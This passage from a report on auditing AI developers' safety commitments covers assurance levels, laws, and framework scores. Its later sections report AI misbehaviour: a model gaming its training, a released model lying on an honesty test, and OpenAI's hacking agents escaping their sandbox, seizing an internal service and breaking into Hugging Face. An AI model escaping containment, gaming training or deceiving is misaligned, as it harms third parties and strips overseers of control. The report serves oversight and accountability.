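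Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer and find that none has everything a compliance review needs. The big accounting firms know how to review compliance and protect secrets, but have little experience of advanced AI. Firms that evaluate AI models have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm lead the review and hire an evaluation firm to help. This is sensible, but it costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

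### Four levels of assurance

Outside audits can range from a few weeks of testing to permanent surveillance, and a company could call itself "independently audited" after either. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels give more confidence in the auditors' conclusion, but they don't mean that the company is safer, because auditors could be very confident that its safeguards are terrible.

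| Level | Auditors' work and access | What they could still miss | Rough cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months testing one system, with some confidential documents | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work on key systems, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; secret training of models; skilled fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
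| AAL-3, high | Several years with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Constant checks by several teams, including unannounced inspections and tests of hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

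Brundage and colleagues made these estimates in January 2026 and describe the costs as very uncertain. The dates for the two highest levels also assume that somebody soon invests heavily in the technology. Several contributors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI models and could get more work if companies adopted the proposal. This is a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

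They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage to be one of the first AAL-1 audits. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist of assumptions, and METR rated the strength of the evidence, mostly without inspecting the sensitive material itself.

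At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. An outside auditor reviewing the invented developer's two-person rule at this level would read the procedure, perhaps interview the head of security, and report no obvious problem. The internal auditors are less independent, but they checked all 4,000 accesses and found four breaches, so their evidence is much better in this case.

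### Inside and outside auditors compared

Internal auditors usually have more access than outside auditors. They can attend routine meetings, notice when a procedure changes and ask follow-up questions the next day. Outside auditors see only what their contract allows, and a company can keep them away from an awkward subject by defining the scope narrowly. At the highest levels of assurance, outside auditors could examine anything, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit.

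The need to protect confidential information is another reason to use internal auditors rather than external ones. Homewood and colleagues cite 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Most third parties aren't auditors, so the figure doesn't measure the risk of an external audit, though each additional organisation with access gives attackers another target. But insiders can also leak or steal information, and an external auditor may find security weaknesses that the company missed.

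Outside auditors are generally more independent because they have other clients and don't depend on the company's managers for promotion. This advantage shrinks if the company is their largest client, and an internal auditor backed by a determined board may be freer to criticise than an outside firm worried about its contract.

People outside the company judge an auditor's credibility by what they can see, such as who an outside auditor is and, if the company agrees to publish it, the auditor's own report. Homewood and colleagues describe several degrees of disclosure, from silence to a detailed report with planned corrections. Their least ambitious suggestion is to acknowledge publicly that a review took place. The public would learn almost nothing about compliance from this, but the company could still gain a reputation for openness.

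Internal auditors should be most useful for checking whether managers have carried out corrections. An outside reviewer who visits once a year may not learn until the next visit that a correction was never made, while internal auditors can test it the following month. But they can't force managers to act, and an outside report gives managers another reason to do so if customers or the government will read it. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that a company could promise in advance to delay certain steps, such as releasing a model, until it complies in key areas, so that managers who ignored a finding would delay their own product.

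### How each could use the other's work

Homewood and colleagues regard internal and outside reviews as complements because their strengths differ. They suggest that a company complete an internal review first and fix what it finds, which should make the outside review cheaper. The outside reviewers should still see the original internal findings. Otherwise they would learn that the company complies now, but not that it was breaking its commitment until recently.

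Outside reviewers can rely on the internal auditors' work, but the more they rely on it, the less protection their review adds. Suppose internal auditors would miss a certain serious breach 30% of the time, and outside reviewers working from scratch would miss it 40% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. If the outside reviewers accept the internal auditors' conclusions without rechecking them, the chance is 30%, the same as with no outside review. If they recheck a random half of the commitments and accept the internal conclusions on the rest, the chance is 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 30% = 21%.

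These invented figures probably overstate the benefit of a second check, because the two teams' mistakes are often related. If an engineer has deleted entries from the access log, both teams may examine the same incomplete log and find nothing. Outsiders would add more protection by using a different source of evidence, such as the storage system's records, than by repeating the internal auditors' test.

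Internal auditors can also use outsiders' work. The IIA's Standard 9.5 requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work. Schuett adds that providers should use the same terms and risk thresholds and, where appropriate, submit a joint report, because a board that receives many unconnected reports can tire of them and overlook the gaps.

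At the invented developer, a specialist firm could test the model for dangerous capabilities, which the internal auditors may not be able to do well. The internal auditors could then check facts that the firm can't easily see from outside, such as whether the developer released the version the firm had tested, whether managers withheld documents the firm had asked for, and whether managers carried out the firm's recommendations. The auditors could do most of this without AI expertise.

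### Evaluators who stay inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also called for coordination within the industry on the pace of progress and for cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

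So far the idea has publicly produced mostly pledges, so it is too early to judge the results. It is attractive because an evaluator who works on site could see daily practice as an insider does while having an outside employer. Among Brundage and colleagues' levels, this comes closest to AAL-3, in which auditors stay for several years. But AAL-3 also requires that auditors can examine any system or decision, that someone other than the company funds them, and that an oversight body receives their full reports. Evaluators who worked on site under none of these conditions might learn less than a good internal auditor.

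Outside evaluators might also grow too close to the people they work with. One of Wells Fargo's audit executives wanted the managers he audited to see him as a partner, and an evaluator who eats lunch with the same researchers every day for three years could come to want the same. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each replacement would need time to learn how the company works.

The evaluators' role depends largely on who receives their findings. Evaluators who report only to management would do much the same job as the second line, while reporting to the board would make them resemble outside specialists on an internal audit team. Unless they can publish their findings or inform a regulator, they would give the public nothing that internal audit doesn't already offer. The pledge to host evaluators is also a published commitment, so internal auditors could test it by comparing the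 access evaluators requested with the access the company granted.

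## What laws and company policies require

AI developers must publish a lot about how they manage severe risks, but few rules specify who must check whether they do what they say. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring an internal audit function. American states mostly require disclosure, and the companies' own frameworks rarely mention internal audit.

A duty to disclose does not by itself require an audit, so a developer that must publish its safety framework can fulfil that duty even if nobody ever tests whether staff follow it.

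### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but they may also do so in other ways. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

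The code's chapter on safety and security covers models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about these risks. This division of roles closely follows the three lines model, in which the third line provides assurance. Measure 8.1 of the code gives a chief audit executive as an example of who could hold the assurance role and report to the board.

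The example is not binding, so a signatory could give the role to someone else. To find out whether a signatory has internal audit in the strict sense, a regulator would have to ask who holds the role, whom they report to and whether they also help run the safety programme.

Signatories must also assess their framework at least once a year after a model goes on the market. They must do so sooner if there is reasonable evidence that the framework has become inadequate or that the company isn't following it, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. The assessment must cover both adequacy and adherence, so it combines what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review and a compliance review. A company that has broken its framework must explain why and describe what it has done to correct the fault.

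The assessment is demanding, but the summary of the measure on artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions no requirement that the assessors be independent. The staff who wrote the framework might therefore assess it themselves. A cautious board would ask whoever holds the assurance role to do the assessment, or at least test part of it.

The code makes it harder for a company to change a promise unnoticed. Signatories must record the reason for each change to the framework, along with its version number and date, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If the invented AI developer's two-person rule were in its framework and managers narrowed it to "routine" access, the company would have to give its reason in a document that the AI Office can read. The public would see less, because signatories only have to publish high-level summaries, and only where this helps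 reduce risk.

Signatories also have to keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years. This could help auditors who arrive late, though some access logs may not count as such records.

The code also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, unless an equally safe model is already available to them. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. These evaluators can discover that a model's filters fail, but they can't discover that an engineer copied its weights with only one approval.

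### California's penalty for breaking one's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, report that a developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

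The law therefore turns some promises into legal duties without setting their content. It doesn't require an internal audit function, but developers must disclose the internal governance meant to ensure they carry out the framework, and how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. If a developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

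SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, which gives developers a practical reason to have auditors. A chief executive who wants to announce that the company has followed its framework needs a basis for the claim, and an audit is a better basis than assurances from the people responsible for following it.

The fine is small, however. Suppose the invented developer had put its two-person rule in the framework. The maximum fine would be $4 million if each of the four accesses with only one approval counts as a violation, or $1 million if the faulty override counts as a single violation. Both amounts would score 2 on the sample financial scale in the IIA's guide, which runs from 1 to 5. Auditors who consider only the cost to the company would still give the promise a low priority.

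The law may also discourage precise commitments, because a company can't easily violate a commitment to do something "as appropriate". Such wording is common for other reasons too. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in its framework between February and August 2025. In February, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in August it wrote that it "may" do so. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI made these changes, since California's governor didn't sign it until September, although the company could have expected it.

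An audit finding that would once only have embarrassed a company may now also be evidence of a violation. Managers could respond by asking auditors to avoid the framework or soften their reports. They could also conclude that finding and fixing a breach early is cheaper. It is too soon to know which response will be more common.

Some of the best-known commitments may not be legally enforceable. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework" and addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Breaching the voluntary policy therefore does not automatically breach the document that California can enforce, and a commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy may carry no fine.

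### Other American rules

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred.

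These are duties to disclose, but they give internal auditors something precise to test. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company decides that one has occurred, so managers who take three weeks to decide can still report on time. Auditors could compare the date when an engineer first raised the alarm with the date of that decision.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits of large developers by independent outside auditors from 2028. How much these audits would reveal depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, as an experiment with factories in Gujarat showed.

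As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them. A register could keep out some impostors, but a developer could still pick the most lenient firm on it.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

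A company could have internal controls and a board committee but no internal auditors. The committee would then depend on management and the external auditor for its information. The accord is itself a published commitment, and a fairly easy one to check, since a company either has a board committee and an external auditor or it doesn't.

### An AI standard with an internal audit clause

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its development and use of AI. Adopting it is voluntary, and an outside firm can certify that an organisation meets it. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. The auditors must check whether the AI management system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether the organisation has put the system into effect.

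This is the clearest requirement for internal audit in any of these documents, but it concerns internal audit in the loose sense. The organisation must choose objective and impartial auditors and report the results to the relevant managers. It doesn't have to have a chief audit executive who answers to the board. An engineer from another department could do the audit, provided they weren't auditing their own work.

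Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft have announced certificates for particular services, including Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a certificate has to be read together with its scope. It is evidence that a company audits the management system it covers, but those audits cover a promise in a safety framework only if the company has made the promise part of that system. For example, an auditor could confirm that Copilot's risk assessments were up to date without looking at Microsoft's commitments on catastrophic risk.

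### What twelve frameworks promised about audit

Stelling and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of what developers' safety frameworks contain. They assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a percentage score, quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 51%.

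The overall scores reveal almost nothing about internal audit, because it has so little weight. Risk governance makes up 25% of the total, audit makes up 20% of risk governance, and internal audit is half of that:

0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 2.5%

A company that went from no mention of internal audit to a perfect score would gain two and a half points overall.

To score well on this criterion, a framework has to include a body that provides independent assurance, typically an internal audit function, with the power to review both risks and controls. Most frameworks contain nothing of the kind. The paper is inconsistent about the details, since the scores in its main text differ from those in its full scoring tables:

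| Company | Internal audit, main text | Internal audit, full tables | Outside audit, full tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% or 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 10% |
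| Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The main text gives the number of companies with no score for internal audit as seven in some places and nine in another. Seven must be right, because the passage with the figure of nine lists only seven companies, the same seven as in the full tables. Microsoft comes first in both sets of scores, so the inconsistency doesn't change the main result.

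Microsoft described its AI framework as "subject to Microsoft's broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether the auditors would review AI risks and controls or only check that people had followed procedures. The wording also doesn't commit Microsoft to an audit in any particular year, so an internal audit function with a risk-based plan could leave the framework out for years without contradicting it.

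G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, promised "independent internal audits to verify compliance with our policy". It scored lower than Microsoft because checking compliance is not the same as assessing whether the controls work. The lower score is fair as a judgment of risk management, but G42's wording is better for finding out whether a company keeps its promises, because it commits the company to auditing this specific policy. G42 also promised a yearly external audit of compliance.

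There is reason for caution about G42's scores because SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped G42 write its framework, as the paper discloses. A framework written with the assessors' advice is likely to contain what they look for. The quotations let readers judge the wording themselves, and the wording matters more here than whether it deserves 10% or 50%.

Outside audit was more common than internal audit, but its scope was often narrow. OpenAI promised that third parties would validate its security controls and stress-test its safeguards, but did not promise an audit of whether it followed the framework as a whole. None of the 12 companies committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

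Internal auditors also need a board that will listen to them, and no framework scored well on both internal audit and board oversight. In the full tables, OpenAI and Naver scored 90% for having a board risk committee but 0% for internal audit. Microsoft and G42, the two highest scorers on internal audit, scored 10% and 0% for a board committee. If OpenAI's framework describes its governance fully, its board has a committee that can demand reports and reverse decisions, but no team of its own to test what management reports.

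Some companies also made their frameworks harder to audit. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils to take part in decisions about risk. The third version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". An internal auditor could still find out who had made a decision, but could no longer check this against a published statement of who should have made it.

Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on whether a commitment appeared in the document, not how good it was or whether staff kept it, so the scores don't measure a company's conduct. A small developer might promise yearly audits because it expects never to build a dangerous model, and a large one might do more than it promises.

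### What Anthropic's policy now requires

Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study scored it. Part of its 25% for internal audit came from a passage on security in which the company expected audits to include "independent validation" of its risk assessments. That passage is not in the July 2026 version, in which Anthropic still promises a regular internal review but does not say who will conduct it.

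Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and update the board every quarter on these reports, whether or not they are substantiated. In March 2026, it published a revised reporting procedure that also lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations.

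The board should learn more from a reporting channel than from an annual statement by management, but the channel brings in only what somebody notices and is willing to report. Researchers who forget a testing deadline, for example, won't report missing it, whereas auditors would compare the dates anyway.

The policy provides for two kinds of outside check. Roughly once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. External reviewers may also examine the substance of a Risk Report. They assess whether it contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and whether Anthropic was right to withhold what it removed from the public version. They also identify where they disagree with the report and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further.

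Anthropic has to commission this second kind of review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. For a model to count as "highly capable", Anthropic would have to conclude that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automation was plausibly behind a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A less capable model could pose serious risks without triggering this kind of review.

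However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board, can request an external review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewers. This is a useful protection because managers who want to avoid scrutiny can't rule out a review simply by deciding that neither condition holds.

Anthropic's rules bar the reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic says reviewers should not depend entirely on work from companies like itself. It asks them to publish their findings and restricts them only from revealing confidential information. This goes some way towards the commitment to non-interference that Stelling and colleagues had found in none of the 12 frameworks.

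The reviewers receive the Risk Report, redacted only where the law or the protection of legal rights requires it, and Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions. It doesn't promise them access logs, interviews or a chance to test the safeguards. They could notice a weak argument, but would struggle to discover that a factual claim is false.

The external review may also come late, because it starts after Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the Risk Report. Once they approve it, the two executives share the report with the board and the Trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this in future.

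If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that other developers are already creating, the report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Trust, as well as the executives' approval. This is oversight rather than audit, because directors can approve an argument without anyone having tested the facts behind it.

### The other developers in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent guide to the other large developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded the companies, and the grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

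The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits" and clear authority to make decisions. It made recommendations to each company, but mentioned audit only in those to Google DeepMind and Meta. It advised Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and appoint an executive risk officer, because it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without top executives' agreement. It advised Meta to set up "auditing mechanisms" for its framework. Both companies had scored poorly on audit in the earlier study, so their updates had apparently not fixed this weakness.

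The main governance recommendation for OpenAI was to remove the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that reviews risks and recommends safeguards. The group belongs to the second line because it takes part in the decisions. Making its advice binding would strengthen a control, but OpenAI's directors would still need someone else to tell them whether the control worked.

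The institute praised Anthropic for committing to "third-party audits". That term overstates the yearly review, which covers only procedures. It better describes the external review of Risk Reports, though that is required only in rare cases.

The institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework. Without one, even a well-staffed internal audit team would have few public promises to test. A company may still have an unpublished framework. Under the EU code, for instance, a signatory must give its framework to the AI Office but doesn't always have to publish even a summary.

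### What silence in a framework means

Seven of the 12 frameworks scored nothing for internal audit, including those of Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. All three are listed companies with internal audit functions, as is Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. A zero score therefore doesn't prove that a company had no internal auditors. Frameworks are short public documents about severe risks, and companies may have seen no reason to describe a team that already existed.

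Those audit teams do not necessarily check the safety promises. American law requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and this alone can take up much of an internal audit team's time. The auditors may lack the expertise to examine tests for dangerous capabilities, or may never have included the safety framework in their audit universe, the list of everything they could audit. Even excellent auditors at Alphabet could have no view on whether Google DeepMind follows its framework.

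A mention of internal audit in a framework does not show that an audit has taken place. A company could tell outsiders more, without revealing any secrets, by disclosing whether the framework is in the audit plan, when the auditors last examined it, whether they tested the controls or only read the procedures, and which board committee received the report. None of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues quote on internal audit commits a company to publishing these facts.

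## Whether AI developers have kept their commitments, and who found out

Outsiders can't read AI developers' internal audit reports, so the public record of kept and broken commitments comes from researchers who score company documents, from watchdogs, from the companies' own admissions, and from incidents that affected other organisations. Who noticed each lapse shows what a company's internal checks caught and what they missed.

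### Scores based on public documents

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as safety testing, model weight security and public reporting. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

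The researchers derived 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the commitments. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

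| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't be higher than 21%.

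Companies scored 0 whenever the researchers found no adequate evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, so a 0 doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. If the invented developer's two-person rule had been an indicator, a company that followed the rule but kept it secret would score 0. The invented developer would score 1 because it announced the rule, even though it then built an override that broke it.

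A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. It has much less reason to hide a reward for outsiders who report faults, since nobody can respond to an offer they haven't heard of. The zeros that eight companies scored on offering such rewards are therefore better evidence of a broken promise than the zeros on protecting model weights.

The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they didn't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. The scores are also out of date. Anthropic was the only company to get credit for an insider-threat programme, but the scoring ended about five months before Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats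 its security standard covered.

### What the companies replied

In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories to report separately on what they had done about each commitment. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that the company continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". The reply covered safety testing, watermarks and the encryption of customers' data, but not model weights. Google went through the commitments by number. It said it kept its models within its own infrastructure, where it could apply its security framework, and then described its work with industry partners in response to the commitment on weights. Neither company explained who could access the weights or how it would notice an employee copying them.

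Some companies publish their own progress reports. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic's web page *Voluntary commitments* for matching the company's actions to each promise, though they don't treat it as proof that Anthropic kept its promises. They reject some other companies' claims. Salesforce, for instance, took credit for a programme that rewards people who report security faults, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

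An internal auditor could use the 30 indicators as draft criteria and examine the evidence the researchers couldn't see. The company could then publish the auditor's conclusion on its insider-threat programme without describing its defences. That would distinguish companies that had a safeguard but hadn't disclosed it from those that didn't have one.

### Disputes raised by a watchdog

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares AI companies' conduct against their safety frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the group's main complaints.

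The first concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI announced at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

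OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. The dispute could matter legally, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks.

Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards would depend on a condition that nobody can reliably test, because the company says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. An auditor who reviewed the framework before the release could have reported this, and the board could have had the wording fixed. It's much harder to interpret a rule impartially once a model is ready for release.

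The complaint against xAI is that it broke its own limit on how often a model may lie. In August 2025, xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control may be greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do.

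An auditor could have asked for the record of that exception. If someone with the authority to approve it did so before the release and wrote down why, the board could at least judge the reasoning. If xAI only thought of the exception after people complained, it had ignored its limit.

It is less clear whether Google kept its commitment to run new risk evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. On 12 February 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Outsiders could only infer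 this from the dates, but an internal auditor could have checked whether the model running was the one Google had tested.

The Midas Project is a critic of these companies and chose which cases to pursue. It also relied largely on facts the companies had disclosed, such as OpenAI's admission on page 29. A watchdog that relies on disclosures will catch a company that publishes awkward details more easily than one that omits them.

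### What Anthropic has reported about itself

Anthropic described the late tests and other lapses it found in 2024 as minor. It disclosed a more serious lapse in its second Risk Report, in August 2026.

Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that the discovery led the company to revise a previous risk rating, though the new rating was still no higher than "low".

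Whether this broke a commitment depends on whether the promise covered contractors. Contractors are presumably less likely than anonymous members of the public to be looking for a weapon, but the filters are meant to stop the rare person who is.

A planned audit could have tested this with little work, because the filters were off continuously for a whole group of users for eleven months, affecting an average of about 12 million chats a month. An auditor who checked a single one of those chats could have found the fault, but would have had to know to look there. If contractors had accounted for 1% of all chats (an invented figure), a random sample of 59 would have had only a 45% chance of including one of theirs. An auditor would have done better to list every way people could reach the models and check a few chats from each.

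Anthropic's staff have caught some problems sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how in February they noticed a model learning to game its training and undid three days of work. They also found that some training runs had accidentally used the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, and it returned those to use only after fixing them.

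Anthropic found a weakness in this process too. Its automated monitors had flagged some faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. An internal auditor could test that correction by having someone else re-judge a random sample of dismissed warnings. Counting the warnings that reviewers had dealt with would not reveal the problem, because the count would include those wrongly dismissed.

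### How OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test environment's isolation had failed, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards to measure what the models could do.

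OpenAI described the events in a technical report on 26 August. Its staff had several chances to notice that something was wrong:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and getting forbidden access to the internet | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response are still unaware of how significant the messages are |
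| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Staff trace the activity to a hacking test; the on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, shut it down and fix the faults they know about; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
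| 19 July | A third alert concerns activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stops the tests and discovers the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI took at least a week to discover that its models were responsible. By then, eight weeks had passed since a team first saw the forbidden internet access. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was involved.

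Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Although hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, staff knew on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, and the company restarted its hacking tests two days later.

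A planned audit could have examined what happens after an alert. For each of 20 recent alerts, the auditors could have asked who decided whether to stop the activity, what rule they applied and whether senior staff heard about it. If the on-call staff had no written rule for stopping a test, the auditors could have reported this without knowing anything about hacking. They might also have found that one team knew about the messages between agents but the people responsible for incidents didn't.

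Follow-up would have been harder. If auditors had insisted on a test of the July repairs before the hacking tests resumed, they would probably have confirmed that the known faults were gone. But the agents then got out through a different fault that nobody had known about. The auditors would have needed specialists to attack the whole environment to have a chance of finding that fault, and even the specialists might have missed it.

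### Who has checked OpenAI's corrections

OpenAI promised stronger isolation, wider monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions, changes to training, and a clearer procedure for incidents. The procedure is the easiest of these to audit. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also plans to specify who may decide to stop a test.

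OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It says its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the investigation and the corrections. The Safety Advisory Group is part of the second line, so its review was not independent of management.

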